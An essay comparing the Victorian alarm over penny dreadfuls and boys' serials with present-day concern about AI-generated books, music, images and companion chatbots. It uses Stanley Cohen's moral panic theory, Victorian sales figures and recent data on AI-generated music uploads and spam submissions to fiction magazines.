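# Moral Panic, Penny Dreadfuls and Public Alarm about AI-Generated Fiction and Media

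## Penny dreadfuls and AI-generated media

Penny dreadfuls were serial stories that publishers in Victorian Britain sold in weekly parts for a penny each. They were about highwaymen, pirates, stolen heirs and London criminals. From the 1860s most of the buyers were working-class boys, and for decades afterwards magistrates and journalists blamed the stories for boys' thefts and sometimes for murders. In the 2020s AI-generated books, songs, pictures and conversation have caused similar alarm, much of it again about young people. The Victorian episode is an obvious precedent, but comparing the two properly requires some knowledge of what the boys were buying.

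### What a penny bought

Each weekly part, or number, had eight pages, or occasionally sixteen. According to the historian Judith Flanders in *Victorian Penny Dreadfuls*, a black-and-white picture usually filled the top half of the front page, and the text ran in double columns to the foot of the last page, where it stopped even if it was mid-sentence. The picture, a woodcut, was a large part of what sold the number. One regular reader described an engraving of a man hanging over a fire and said that some people would "go mad" if they couldn't find out what he had done. Few copies survive because the paper was flimsy and buyers passed them round until they fell to pieces, according to a study guide from Perlego.

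Most of the writers worked anonymously and were paid by the piece, and a story ran for as long as it sold. Edward Lloyd, the leading publisher of the 1840s, issued serials of 6 to 206 parts, according to *Romances and Penny Serials*, a history of that side of his business. A letter to the New York Times in 1904 described Lloyd at his desk with a set of speaking tubes, ordering one author to end a sea story within two issues because a rival subject had just become a hit on the stage. The letter is a late and probably polished recollection, but it is consistent with how much the serials varied in length. Continuity suffered. Flanders found that one character in *Gentleman Jack*, which ran for four years, dies twice.

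G. W. M. Reynolds, a contemporary of Lloyd, wrote 35 to 40 million words across 58 novels between 1835 and 1864, according to an estimate cited in Hodgson's thesis on him. That is more than 3,000 words a day.

### Bloods and dreadfuls

Historians usually divide the trade in two. The penny bloods of the 1830s to 1850s sold mainly to working-class adults, and Lloyd and Reynolds dominated them. Lloyd began with pirates, highwaymen and imitations of Dickens, then moved on to vampires and the murderous barber Sweeney Todd, although most of his list in the 1840s was extravagant love and adventure stories. Reynolds was a radical journalist who supported Chartism, the campaign for working men's votes. His *Mysteries of London*, which began in 1844, contrasted the misery of the slums with the pleasures of the idle rich. Together with its sequel, it ran for twelve years, 624 issues and nearly 4.5 million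 words.

Serials for boys came later, in the early 1860s, when publishers began to adapt the adult formula for younger buyers. The most successful of these publishers was Edwin Brett, an engraver who had moved in Chartist circles. Banham (2006), in *Boys of England and Edwin J. Brett, 1866-99*, traces how Brett built up the juvenile list of the Newsagents' Publishing Company in Fleet Street. He gave away the first issue of each new serial with the last issue of an old one, and let newsagents return unsold copies. In November 1866 he launched *Boys of England*, a weekly magazine of sixteen large pages that mixed several serials with articles on science and sport, readers' letters and prize draws.

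Brett presented the magazine as a weapon against "pernicious literature", but his own company had published a good deal of it. Some people in authority accepted the distinction between the two. Adcock (2009), in *Penny Numbers of Obscene Nature*, reprints an 1868 report about a fourteen-year-old prisoner whom the police had found carrying both *Boys of England* and *Tales of Highwaymen*. The magistrate condemned *Tales of Highwaymen* and judged *Boys of England* harmless, although both came from the same address.

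"Penny dreadful" was a term of abuse, and scholars disagree about when it appeared. Adcock dates it to about 1867 and Rebecca Nesvet, in a 2026 essay on The Victorian Web, to 1869–70, while Banham finds it in common use only around 1874. "Penny blood" is a modern label of convenience for the older serials. Nesvet also doubts that the penny dreadful was ever a clearly recognisable genre. Publishers often designed penny fiction for the whole family, including women and girls, and much of it alarmed nobody. The collectors who later preserved the serials had read them as boys and remembered them as boys' reading. Her argument matters for any comparison with the present because it implies that the phrase "penny dreadful" already reflects what critics chose to worry about.

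### Why it could be so cheap

Lloyd could sell fiction for a penny in the 1830s because cylinder presses were by then plentiful and fairly cheap. *Industrial Innovation*, a companion history of his firm, mentions a print run of 50,000 for his *Penny Pickwick*, far more than a small hand-cranked press could print.

Taxes held printers back longer than engineering did. The government taxed paper at a penny-halfpenny a pound, collected by the sheet, and newspapers had to have their sheets stamped before printing. London printers therefore had no use for a press that ran from a continuous reel, even though papermakers had known how to make continuous paper since about 1800. Parliament ended the duty on advertisements in 1853, the newspaper stamp in 1855 and the paper duty in 1861. By then Lloyd had left serial fiction for newspapers. According to Fleet Street Heritage, in 1856 he imported American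 rotary presses that could make 15,000 impressions an hour. When paper ran short, he began making his own from esparto, a North African grass.

Brett therefore entered a trade with falling costs and railways to carry the stock. His market was also unusually young. Banham reports that as much as 45 per cent of the population of England and Wales in the 1860s was between five and twenty years old. Most of these children could read even before the Education Act of 1870, which aimed to put every child under ten in school. Most of the older ones had full-time or part-time jobs and could spend a penny a week without asking anyone.

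According to the only surviving account of his costs for *Boys of England*, which Banham does not vouch for, Brett paid authors fifty shillings an instalment, the same again for typesetting, and five shillings per thousand copies for printing, plus the cost of paper. The trade bought the magazine at fifty shillings a thousand and sold it for a little over eighty-three. If these figures are roughly right, the writing cost very little per copy. At a sale of 150,000, the author of an instalment earned one penny for every 250 copies. Paper and distribution were the main expenses, and the trade reckoned that a penny weekly had to sell about 30,000 copies to cover its costs. Publishers could therefore afford to commission plenty of fiction, but not to keep printing titles that sold poorly.

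### Sales and readers

Britain had no common system for recording circulation until 1931, so nearly every Victorian figure is a publisher's claim or a later estimate. For Reynolds's *The Mysteries of London*, Interesting Literature's *The Forgotten Victorian Novelist Who Outsold Dickens* (2014) gives 40,000 copies a week at its height and a million in all before the bound volumes appeared. Valancourt Books, a modern publisher of the novel, gives 50,000 a week on its page for *The Mysteries of London Volume I* and attributes the million to the bound volumes instead. Dickens's monthly parts averaged between 30,000 and 40,000 copies, according to The Victorian Web, though one of his weekly publications reached 100,000. By these figures, Reynolds sold about as many copies in a week as Dickens usually sold in a month, to people who could not have afforded the shilling that a Dickens part cost.

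*Boys of England* sold even more. Brett claimed 150,000 a week within months of its launch, and Banham finds some support for this in the magazine's numbered prize tickets, since winning numbers above 100,000 were common. The higher figure of 250,000 for the 1870s, which The Victorian Web repeats, is less well supported. Banham could not discover where it came from, and Brett seems never to have claimed it, although a rival editor wrote in 1874 that the best boys' papers could sell that many. Smaller competitors reached 70,000 or 75,000.

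Sales figures understate the audience because people read the serials aloud to one another. The Reading Experience Database includes a boy's statement about his friend Bill, who "couldn't read a bit" but listened to other boys reading about highwaymen until his head was full of it. The boy was speaking to a society for rescuing young criminals, which had reasons to want such an account, but listening to others read was common.

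### The Wild Boys of London

The Newsagents' Publishing Company issued *The Wild Boys of London; or, The Children of Night*, the most notorious of the boys' serials, between 1864 and 1866. Springhall (2010), in *The 'Penny Dreadful'*, puts it at 103 weekly parts of eight double-columned pages, or about 800,000 words, ten times the length of an average modern thriller. A penny bought nearly 8,000 words. The publisher advertised it to "every maiden and wife, every youth and husband, every boy", so it was not yet aiming only at the young.

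Tsuchiya (土屋) gives the fullest account of the plot in *The Wild Boys of London に関する一考察*, an article in Japanese. Years before the story opens, Stephen Grantham kidnapped the true heir to the title of Lord Wintermerle and took the title for himself. Two secret societies, one led by Grantham, fight over the papers that would prove the heir's claim. A gang of street boys and a criminal called Savage Mike get caught up in the struggle. The hero at the outset is Dick Lane, an honest bricklayer's son who wonders why people starve in a city with plenty to spare. Dick lectures one of the gang about his taste for penny serials in which, the boy says happily, "somebody's killed every week". Tsuchiya counts 105 parts in the serial, while Springhall counts 103.

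Dick drops out after number 33, less than a third of the way through, and returns only in the closing chapter, which briefly reports that his business is thriving and that he keeps his parents in comfort. While he is gone, most of the cast abruptly moves to Australia. Social protest gives way to jokes and to scenes of attempted rape, which a knock at the door tends to interrupt. A newcomer kills Grantham, the villain of the entire story, in a few lines. Nobody knows who wrote the story, but Tsuchiya names six authors then working for the company and suspects one or more of them. A change of author might explain some of the abrupt shifts.

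Critics disagreed about the serial, partly because some had read more of it than others. A writer in *The London Review* in 1865, who seems to have read nearly half, noticed that the boys served as instruments for punishing wrongdoers. Five years later, a writer for the *Pall Mall Gazette* found the reissue simply indecent, having read, Tsuchiya infers, only number 33. Police later seized copies of a reissue. In 1882, an article on street gangs in the same newspaper, reprinted in Jack the Ripper Tour's *The Fighting Gangs of London*, described the serial as a "text-book of crime" about pickpockets who lived in luxury one day and in sewers the next. How many copies the serial sold is unknown, but its repeated reissue suggests that people bought it.

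### Four kinds of AI-generated media

AI-generated media are text, images, sound or video made wholly or largely by a generative model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of existing work and produces new material on request. Current public alarm focuses on four kinds.

Of all AI-generated media, AI-written books and stories are the most like the penny serial. A user can generate a novel-length text with a chatbot in an afternoon and put it on sale through a self-publishing site, and by late 2026 online shops routinely carry such books. Nobody has a firm count of them, because one can seldom tell from a finished text whether a chatbot wrote it.

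A companion chatbot plays the role of a friend, romantic partner or fictional character in an ongoing conversation with its user. Millions of people, including many teenagers, use these chatbots, and others use general-purpose assistants in the same way.

AI tools can make synthetic images and video from a typed description or an existing photograph. These tools are now built into ordinary phones and chat services, where hundreds of millions of people can use them. Their worst product is the sexual deepfake, a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person made without their consent.

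AI music means whole songs, including vocals, that a program generates from a line or two of instructions. Making one requires no musical training, and the large streaming services carry many of them alongside other music.

These four have less in common with one another than Lloyd's bloods had with Brett's boys' papers. A precedent drawn from cheap fiction might well fit a dull machine-written novel, which wastes a reader's money, but not a sexual deepfake, which injures a particular person who may never have used the software.

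The public reaction to penny dreadfuls is usually called a moral panic, meaning a period of alarm in which people define something as a threat to shared values and react out of proportion to the harm it does. Calling the response to AI another moral panic assumes that the harm is again small, which is in dispute. Public alarm can follow a familiar pattern and still be about a real danger. Does the Victorian alarm predict how people are now reacting to AI-generated media, and does it also predict that they will turn out to have been wrong?

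## Stanley Cohen's account of how a moral panic unfolds

The theory of moral panics began with Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined how British newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who clashed at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. Another British sociologist, Jock Young, may have used the phrase "moral panic" in print first, according to *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008).

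Cohen's book sketches a typical panic in its opening paragraph. It also uses a longer sequence borrowed from research on disasters and a feedback loop from criminology. These three accounts overlap, but they do not fit together neatly. Textbooks often reduce the theory to five stages, though the book contains no such list.

### Six moves, seven phases and a loop

Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, numbered the moves in the opening paragraph. In plainer words than Cohen's, they are:

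1. A condition, an episode, a person or a group comes to look like a threat to a society's values and interests.
2. The mass media portray it in a stylised and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians "and other right-thinking people" take up a moral stand against it.
4. Recognised experts offer their diagnoses and solutions.
5. People work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
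6. The condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

The sixth move concerns the condition rather than the alarm about it, so Cohen allowed from the start that the condition might get worse. He also allowed that the object of a panic might be new or long familiar, and that the panic might leave behind only folklore or might change the law. The order of the moves is not fixed either. Critcher points out that Cohen distrusted sequences even as he produced one, and that a panic can stall or change direction at any point.

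Cohen came across the research on disasters late in his work. Sociologists who studied floods, tornadoes and bombing raids had divided a typical disaster into seven phases: warning, when people first suspect danger; threat, when they see specific signs of it; impact; inventory, when survivors form a first picture of what has happened; rescue; remedy, which is slower, more organised relief; and recovery. Cohen reduced these to four: warning, which now included threat; impact; inventory; and "reaction", which combined rescue, remedy and recovery.

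Cohen knew that the disaster analogy was imperfect because, unlike the response to a flood, the public response to rule-breaking can affect how much of it follows. To explain this effect, he used a model by the criminologist Leslie Wilkins. Some people break a rule, or merely dress oddly, and others punish them for it. The punishment cuts them off from conventional society, so they come to see themselves as outsiders and seek out others in the same position. They then break more rules, which brings more punishment. In Cohen's version, each reaction contributes to the next warning and the next impact, so the sequence becomes a cycle.

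Cohen said at the time that this amplification did not have to happen. Thirty years later, in the introduction to his third edition, he went further and called the link between moral panics and folk devils the weakest in the book. A folk devil is a type of person whom the press and the authorities present as the embodiment of a threat. Cohen conceded that the idea of newspaper coverage producing more deviance depended on a thin psychology of triggers, contagion and suggestibility. Critcher adds that Cohen had found it difficult to prove that Mods and Rockers came to see themselves as the press portrayed them.

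The loop is weaker still when the alarm is about a medium, because a serial story can't adopt a label the way a teenager can. Publicity might still increase sales, and Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a panic about drugs at raves to advertise their music.

### Clacton, Easter 1964

The first disturbance took place at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. The weather was wet, and Easter Sunday was the coldest for eighty years. Shopkeepers had few customers. The teenagers, many from London, had little to do, and a rumour went round that cafés and bars were refusing to serve them. Some groups scuffled and threw stones, while others roared up and down on motorbikes and scooters. People broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police were unprepared and short of men. Cohen described the two days as unpleasant,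 oppressive and sometimes frightening.

On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report. The headlines included "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups" in the *Daily Telegraph*, "Youngsters Beat Up Town – 97 Leather Jacket Arrests" in the *Daily Express*, and "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests" in the *Daily Mirror*.

The number of arrests was correct, but the police charged only 24 of those 97 people, and only about a tenth of the offenders faced a charge involving violence. The other charges included stealing half a pint of petrol and obtaining a sevenpenny ice cream by fraud. Cohen collected the local authorities' damage estimates, as quoted in the local press, for Clacton and for the three resorts that had trouble at Whitsun, seven weeks later.

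| Resort | Estimated damage | Arrests | Damage per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clacton | £513 | 97 | about £5 |
| Brighton | £400 | 76 | about £5 |
| Margate | £250 | 64 | about £4 |
| Bournemouth | £100 | 56 | about £2 |

The damage at Clacton came to about eight months' wages for the best paid of the offenders, a window cleaner who earned £15 a week. That was a real cost, but a small one for a town that youngsters were said to have beaten up.

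Cohen also recorded contrary evidence. Of the 24 people charged, 23 had previous convictions, and he thought this hard core was more noticeable at Clacton than at any later event. Court figures also miss a good deal of vandalism because many vandals are never caught.

### How the newspapers built the picture

Cohen gave most attention to the inventory, the phase in which the press forms the first public picture of what happened. He identified three processes in this phase.

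One was exaggeration and distortion. Within days of Clacton, the *Daily Mirror*'s assistant editor conceded privately that the story was "a little over-reported". If someone overturned a boat, reporters wrote that "boats" had been overturned, and sometimes they told a single incident twice so that it sounded like two. Some reports claimed that all the dance halls near the seafront had been smashed, although every resident knew that there was only one.

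A true story could also mislead. A boy at Margate told the magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and the papers repeated this as proof that the Mods and Rockers were rich. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque, but few papers printed this. Four years later, someone at a magistrates' conference told Cohen the story to show that fines had no effect on such people.

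Almost every press report also assumed that the trouble would happen again, and interviewers asked teenagers about their plans for the next Bank Holiday. When nothing happened, the papers reported that too. In 1965 the *Daily Mirror* headed a report from a peaceful resort "Hastings – Without Them", and in 1966 a Brighton paper used the subheading "Violence" over the news that there had been none. Cohen thought such predictions helped to bring about the trouble, because young people who wanted to see a fight learned from them where to go.

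In symbolisation, the third process, a word or an image comes to signify the whole threat. In Cohen's account, the word "Mod" first came to mean a delinquent, then certain clothes and haircuts came to mean "Mod", and finally the clothes and haircuts were enough to arouse hostility by themselves. People could then say "we don't want another Clacton here" and expect everyone to understand. Unrelated events also became associated with the symbol. At Whitsun 1964 a Dublin newspaper printed "Terror Comes to English Resorts. Mutilated Mod Dead In Park". The dead man had been found in a Birmingham park the day before the disturbances began, and his only connection with them was his jacket.

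Cohen attributed the coverage to a dull weekend for news and editors' preference for stories that fit a picture they already have, rather than to a conspiracy among journalists. The behaviour was not new. In 1958 the police at Southend had called for outside help when rival groups fought on the pier, and the British press rarely reported the more serious damage that British holidaymakers had caused in Ostend for years.

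### Press, campaigners, officials and public

Critcher finds four sets of actors in Cohen's account, of which the mass media are the most important. Another set is the moral entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign to have something condemned or banned. Harold Gurden, a Member of Parliament, had called for tougher measures against hooliganism before Whitsun 1964, and afterwards said the new incidents confirmed his warning. Following the sociologist Howard Becker, Cohen notes that such campaigners are in an awkward position because they have to claim both that their methods work and that the problem is getting worse.

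The control culture consists of the police, courts, officials and legislators who respond to the alarm. A Margate magistrate, Dr Simpson, called the offenders before him "Sawdust Caesars", and more than 70 per cent of the public statements Cohen collected from the days after Margate used the phrase or a variant of it. Parliament took up a Malicious Damage Bill in direct response. According to Critcher, Cohen thought such measures were as much a ritual as a remedy.

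The public was harder to convince. Cohen drew on two surveys, one of spectators at Brighton and the other of employers, teachers, youth workers and others in an area he called Northview. Of the Northview group, 40.5 per cent thought the media had exaggerated the affair, and a further 41.3 per cent held the media partly responsible for what had happened. Only 4.5 per cent thought the coverage accurate. Cohen acknowledged that neither group represented the whole country. The Northview group had professional knowledge of young people, and the Brighton spectators could see events for themselves.

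People with neither advantage may have believed more of what they read. Cohen also looked at essays by 25 pupils at a grammar school in the East End of London, who might have been expected to sympathise. Twelve of them proposed harsh remedies, including fire hoses, flogging and time in the stocks on the beach.

A newspaper campaign is therefore poor evidence of what the public believes. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues suggest that public belief may matter little in Britain, where newspapers declare what public opinion is, politicians respond to the newspapers, and new laws can follow whether or not most people were ever alarmed.

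### What makes it a panic

Cohen described moral panic as a process, whereas the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed its attributes in *Moral Panics: The Social Construction of Deviance* (1994). Critcher reports five. There must be concern, which can be measured through opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying, and hostility towards a group that people regard as an enemy of respectable society. There must also be at least some consensus, across society or a large part of it, that the threat is real and that this group is to blame. Finally, there must be disproportionality, a gap between the level of concern and the harm that anyone can show, and volatility, the tendency to erupt and subside quickly.

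Goode and Ben-Yehuda's list is easier to apply than Cohen's narrative, but it changes the emphasis. Cohen often sees the media as the prime movers, while Goode and Ben-Yehuda see them mainly as a channel through which campaigners reach the public. Garland complains that the list leaves out two things essential to Cohen's idea, the moral soul-searching that goes with a panic and the conviction that the trouble is a symptom of something larger, which Cohen summed up as "it's not only this". Commentators on the Mods and Rockers, for example, moved easily from broken deckchairs to pregnant schoolgirls, long hair and anti-nuclear marches.

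In 2002 Cohen added a short list of his own to explain why the Stephen Lawrence case had not become a moral panic. White youths murdered Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, at a London bus stop in 1993, and six years later an official inquiry found institutional racism in the police. The case caused outrage and received enormous publicity, but Cohen thought three elements of a panic were missing.

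A successful panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power and little access to the media. In this case, attention moved from the killers to the police, one of the most powerful bodies in the country. A panic also needs a suitable victim, someone in whom the public can see themselves, and Cohen judged that the British public did not see themselves in young black men from the inner city. Finally, it needs a consensus that the evil is part of the wider society, or soon will be unless somebody acts, but the right-wing press denied that institutional racism existed. Cohen's consensus requires more than Goode and Ben-Yehuda's, because people must agree that the problem is spreading as well as that it is bad.

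Scholars have since argued about whether a powerful group can fill the role of enemy. Many people were angry at bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. David and colleagues report that Cohen was willing to add corporate criminals to the list of folk devils, while Critcher thought bankers were too embedded in the existing order for a panic about them to last.

Consensus may also have become rarer. Garland argues that Cohen was writing about a fairly united establishment and a narrow range of media. The targets of moral campaigns now often have their own spokesmen, experts and outlets, so the result can be a culture war between rival groups instead of a panic about one of them. This does not necessarily mean less alarm. Walsh, in *Social Media And Moral Panics*, concludes that social media on balance intensify collective alarm, contrary to earlier hopes that they would reduce it.

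### Who decides what is proportionate?

Calling a reaction a panic implies that it is too strong, and critics have asked how a sociologist could know that. Cohen's treatment of Margate shows the difficulty. He wrote that the recorded violence there amounted to little more than two stabbings and a man being dropped on to a flower bed, and he contrasted this with the *Daily Express*'s description of a beach smeared with "blood and violence". The newspaper certainly exaggerated, but people who lived in Margate might still have thought two stabbings were reason enough for alarm.

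Cohen replies that the facts can often settle at least part of the question. If research shows that about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, he says, then ordinary social science can show that a newspaper is wrong to say bogus refugees are flooding the country. He concedes that this method has limits, because the number of broken deckchairs does not measure what the deckchairs meant to people, and there is no agreed scale for moral offence. He also accepts that applying a universal measure is in tension with admitting that people construct the measurement.

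Garland largely agrees. He thinks researchers can know rates of conduct, the amount of damage and perhaps even the size of a risk with some objectivity, but that moral judgements will still differ. Disputes are hardest to settle when people fear something that has not happened yet, because nobody has a figure to compare with the fear.

The historian Philip Jenkins had written several books about moral panics when, around 2000, he set out to show that alarm about child pornography on the internet was another one. He found that the material was widespread and worse than he had imagined, and he wrote a book calling for more concern. Garland uses the case to show how far a scholar's own moral views decide what gets called a panic. It also shows that a sceptic who examines the evidence can find that the alarm was justified.

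Cohen wrote in 2002 that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. He insisted that the label does not mean that nothing happened. Some panics are about something that did not exist, such as the scare in the 1980s and 1990s about satanic cults abusing children. But child abuse itself was real, and Garland suggests that an initial panic may have helped force it onto the political agenda.

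### A label with a political history

The complaint that "moral panic" is a political weapon has some basis in its history. Garland traces the phrase to young sociologists of the 1960s who were often closer in culture to the drug-takers they studied than to the police. They argued that the problem was small and that respectable society's morals were out of date. This approach suited soft drugs and odd clothes, but when left-wing scholars extended it to street robbery in the 1970s, critics replied that robbery has victims. By the 1980s Jock Young himself was urging the left to take crime seriously.

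Cohen considered the complaint and illustrated it with an imaginary exchange in which a tabloid reports that a schoolgirl has attacked a teacher, a columnist in *The Guardian* warns of a moral panic, and the *Daily Telegraph* accuses the columnist of sneering at the fears of ordinary people. He then suggested that the term might be a neutral tool that left-wing liberals happen to have used more than others, that the left might have used it for so long that nobody else can, or that it might have been a weapon from the beginning. He thought all these positions rested on "shifting sands". David and colleagues note that neo-conservatives have since used the idea to complain about panics that they blame on liberal elites.

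Tact also affects who applies the label and when. The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met most of the usual criteria, yet several leading scholars of moral panics declined to call it one when a journalist asked them six months later. Garland thinks they were chiefly unwilling to express scepticism amid so much grief. Other writers applied the term within a few years.

Cohen also suggested that there should be more of something like moral panic. After going on to study how governments and the public deny torture and massacre, he wondered whether campaigners could overcome indifference by deliberately recreating the exaggeration and symbolisation of 1964. He called the results "good" moral panics. According to David and colleagues, Critcher regards the phrase as a contradiction in terms. Garland sympathises with the aim but thinks "panic" is the wrong word, and he observes that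 this branch of sociology has names for overreacting and underreacting but none for reacting appropriately.

Because alarms that later prove justified have no such name of their own, scholars tend to classify them under other headings, such as public health or child protection. The history of moral panics is therefore bound to look like a history of people worrying too much, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from it.

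### The panics that never happened

Cohen listed subjects that had some of the ingredients of a moral panic in Britain but never became full panics, including computer hackers, cloning, alcopops, New Age travellers and commercial surrogacy. Critcher adds internet pornography and rape. David and colleagues contrast eighteenth-century alarm about gin, which led to eight Acts of Parliament, with alarm about "Booze Britain" in the 2000s, which led to no new law, apparently because too many powerful businesses profited from late-night drinking.

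Such failures limit what anyone can predict from the model. Cohen chose the Mods and Rockers because their rise and fall contained all the elements of a panic, and most later scholars also picked episodes that had run their course. Suppose newspapers run lurid headlines about a hundred new things, and ten of these alarms grow into full panics. A scholar who studies only those ten will find lurid headlines early in every case and may conclude that they lead to panic, when they do so only one time in ten. Nobody has counted how many real alarms grow into panics. Cohen wanted comparative research to explain why the same level of a problem produces a panic in one country and not in another.

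Critcher defends the model as an ideal type, a simplified pattern that helps a researcher begin an analysis but does not complete it. That is a fair defence of using the model as a set of questions, but it would not justify concluding from the first two or three stages that the rest will follow.

### From youths to media

Cohen's folk devils were people, but the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner adapted his idea to what people read, watch and play. She uses "media panic" to mean a moral panic about a new medium, usually centred on the young. The debate is emotional and polarised, with the medium seen as either good or bad, and the people who lead it often have a professional or religious stake in how children grow up. Existing media both start and carry the discussion.

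When a newer medium arrives, the previous one begins to seem harmless. In 1909 a philosophy professor at the University of Kansas thought that dime novels, the American counterpart of penny dreadfuls, could take a boy no further than his own limited imagination, whereas films put new things in front of his eyes. According to *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*, critics accused novels, then penny dreadfuls and then films of distracting women from their proper role, and the morals of the young, especially boys, became the usual standard for judging a new medium only in the twentieth century.

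Cohen called the reactions to new media "utterly repetitive and predictable". Closer study suggests that they vary more than he claimed. In *Screen Savers*, Critcher tested the model on film and video games and found it of limited use. He cites research on children and the cinema in 1930s Britain, which concluded that the concern was not a classic panic, because it lasted for decades, many people defended the cinema, and there was a real question about who should see which films. In 1916 the Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, reported that chief constables almost unanimously blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told the Commons that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused.

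The United States came closer to Cohen's pattern in its reaction to many of the same films. A Catholic campaign, which met little resistance, forced the industry to adopt the Hays Code, a list of moral prohibitions that controlled American films until the late 1960s.

### Six expectations for a new medium

Cohen's account and the work that followed it give six things to look for in a moral panic about a new medium, though he did not present them in this form.

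1. Critics will describe the medium as a threat in old terms. Cohen noticed that the objects of panics seem new and at the same time look like familiar evils in disguise. A complaint that nobody could have made about any earlier medium would count against this.

2. A few extreme cases will stand for the whole. Full panics usually need a dramatic case to set them off, and commentators then treat it as typical. Whether it really is typical is a question of numbers, which someone has to collect.

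3. Established voices will unite against a weak enemy. The expectation fails if politicians, experts and newspapers disagree openly, or if the people they blame are rich and well connected.

4. Concern will exceed harm. Since disproportion is part of the definition of a moral panic, the word cannot serve as evidence for it. The harm has to be measured separately, however shrill the headlines are.

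5. Remedies will be more symbolic than effective. Critcher found this often enough to list it among the recurring features of panics, but the Hays Code, which governed what Americans could see at the cinema for decades, is a large exception.

6. The alarm will fade. Cohen thought a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms, although he offered only guesses about why panics end. Alarm can also die down because a remedy worked or because people got used to the harm, so its fading would not prove that it had been baseless.

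## Complaints about the quantity and quality of cheap fiction

Victorian critics objected to both the quantity and the content of cheap fiction. In *Penny Fiction*, an article in the *Quarterly Review* for July 1890, Francis Hitchman described "a complete factory of the literature of rascaldom" in a lane near Fleet Street. In a passage that The Victorian Web reprints, he counted fifteen "mischievous publications" from this factory and blamed such stories for helping to fill the prisons. He admitted that they were not very new. The publisher was largely reprinting old serials, which it kept advertising as re-issues and which sold steadily in the back streets.

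The first of the six expectations is that critics will describe a new medium as a threat in old terms, and Hitchman's terms were already old. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces the complaint about too many books back to Ecclesiastes. It also describes Grub Street, the part of early eighteenth-century London where poor writers produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for whoever would pay. Samuel Johnson, who had started out as a Grub Street writer himself, defined "grubstreet" in his 1755 dictionary as any "mean production". Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market.

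Critics also liked to compare bad reading to bad food. In 1895 a writer in the *Publisher's Circular*, a trade journal, pitied the poor child whose "unsatisfied sense of the beautiful" drove him to seek whatever nourishment he could get, which was vulgar and shocking. Another contributor that year pointed out that the classics were no better morally, yet schools taught them and professors praised them. His remark suggests that some of the hostility was about who was reading and how little they had paid.

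"Slop", the current word for bad AI-generated material, is the same kind of insult. References to AI slop go back to at least 2022, and a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" popularised the term in 2024. The software developer Simon Willison reserved it for material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", but according to Scientific American, people increasingly use it for anything made with AI. People used "penny dreadful" just as loosely. The expectation therefore holds very well for complaints about taste.

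### From many copies to many titles

Hitchman's fifteen titles would seem few today, but they worried him because so many people bought them. A penny weekly had to sell about 30,000 copies to cover its costs, so a publisher who kept fifteen serials in print must have had many readers. The number of titles on sale was therefore reasonable evidence of the dreadfuls' influence.

AI breaks this connection, because a song that costs almost nothing to generate and upload can stay on sale even if nobody listens to it. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the French streaming service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Six months earlier, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) had put the number at almost 75,000. Yet these tracks account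 for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

Even that small share overstates the human audience. AI-generated tracks account for 10 to 30 of every 1,000 plays on Deezer. In 2025 the company judged up to 85 per cent of such plays fraudulent, usually faked to collect royalties. If the highest rate still applies, only about two to five of every 1,000 plays are genuine plays of AI-generated tracks. These tracks make up half of new uploads on a busy day but would then get under 0.5 per cent of the listening.

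The comparison is a little unfair, since streams cover the whole catalogue, including old hits, and any day's new music would be a small part of that. AI music's low share of streams also doesn't show what listeners would choose on their own. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to the company's policy of keeping AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Deezer also sells its detection software to other firms, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem.

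Listeners who avoid AI-generated songs don't seem to do so because the songs sound bad. In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. The survey included a blind test of two AI-generated songs and one human recording, and 97 per cent could not tell the difference. If they had to label all three songs correctly, they did worse than chance, since random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight.

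Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, so a faked play of a track nobody hears takes a little money from everyone else unless the service catches it. Deezer says it removes the fraudulent plays it finds from the pool, and it put fraud at 8 per cent of all its streams in 2025. If AI-generated tracks had the same share of streams then as now, they accounted for at most about a third of the fraud, and the rest involved ordinary recordings.

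### The cost of sorting

Book and magazine editors faced the same imbalance earlier. By 20 February 2023, 38 per cent of that month's submissions to the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had been spam that got the senders banned, according to Willison (2023). Its editor, Neil Clarke, stopped taking submissions and later said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the magazine had been "on track to receive as many generated submissions as legitimate ones".

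Many of the people sending these stories apparently had little interest in science fiction. Clarke learned from other editors that the worst-hit magazines were the ones that paid well and were always open to submissions, because websites promoting ways to make money from writing sent people to them. Chatbots let people submit stories with almost no effort, but editors still needed as long as ever to read them. Editors who want to find new writers have to open every submission, whereas Victorians who despised penny dreadfuls could leave them in the shop.

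*Clarkesworld* reopened within weeks. A few months later, *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* closed its online submissions for the same reason. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, reports that some other magazines closed indefinitely, others banned AI-assisted manuscripts, and editors turned more to writers they already trusted. Favoring known writers saves editors time but puts beginners, who have no reputation yet, at a disadvantage.

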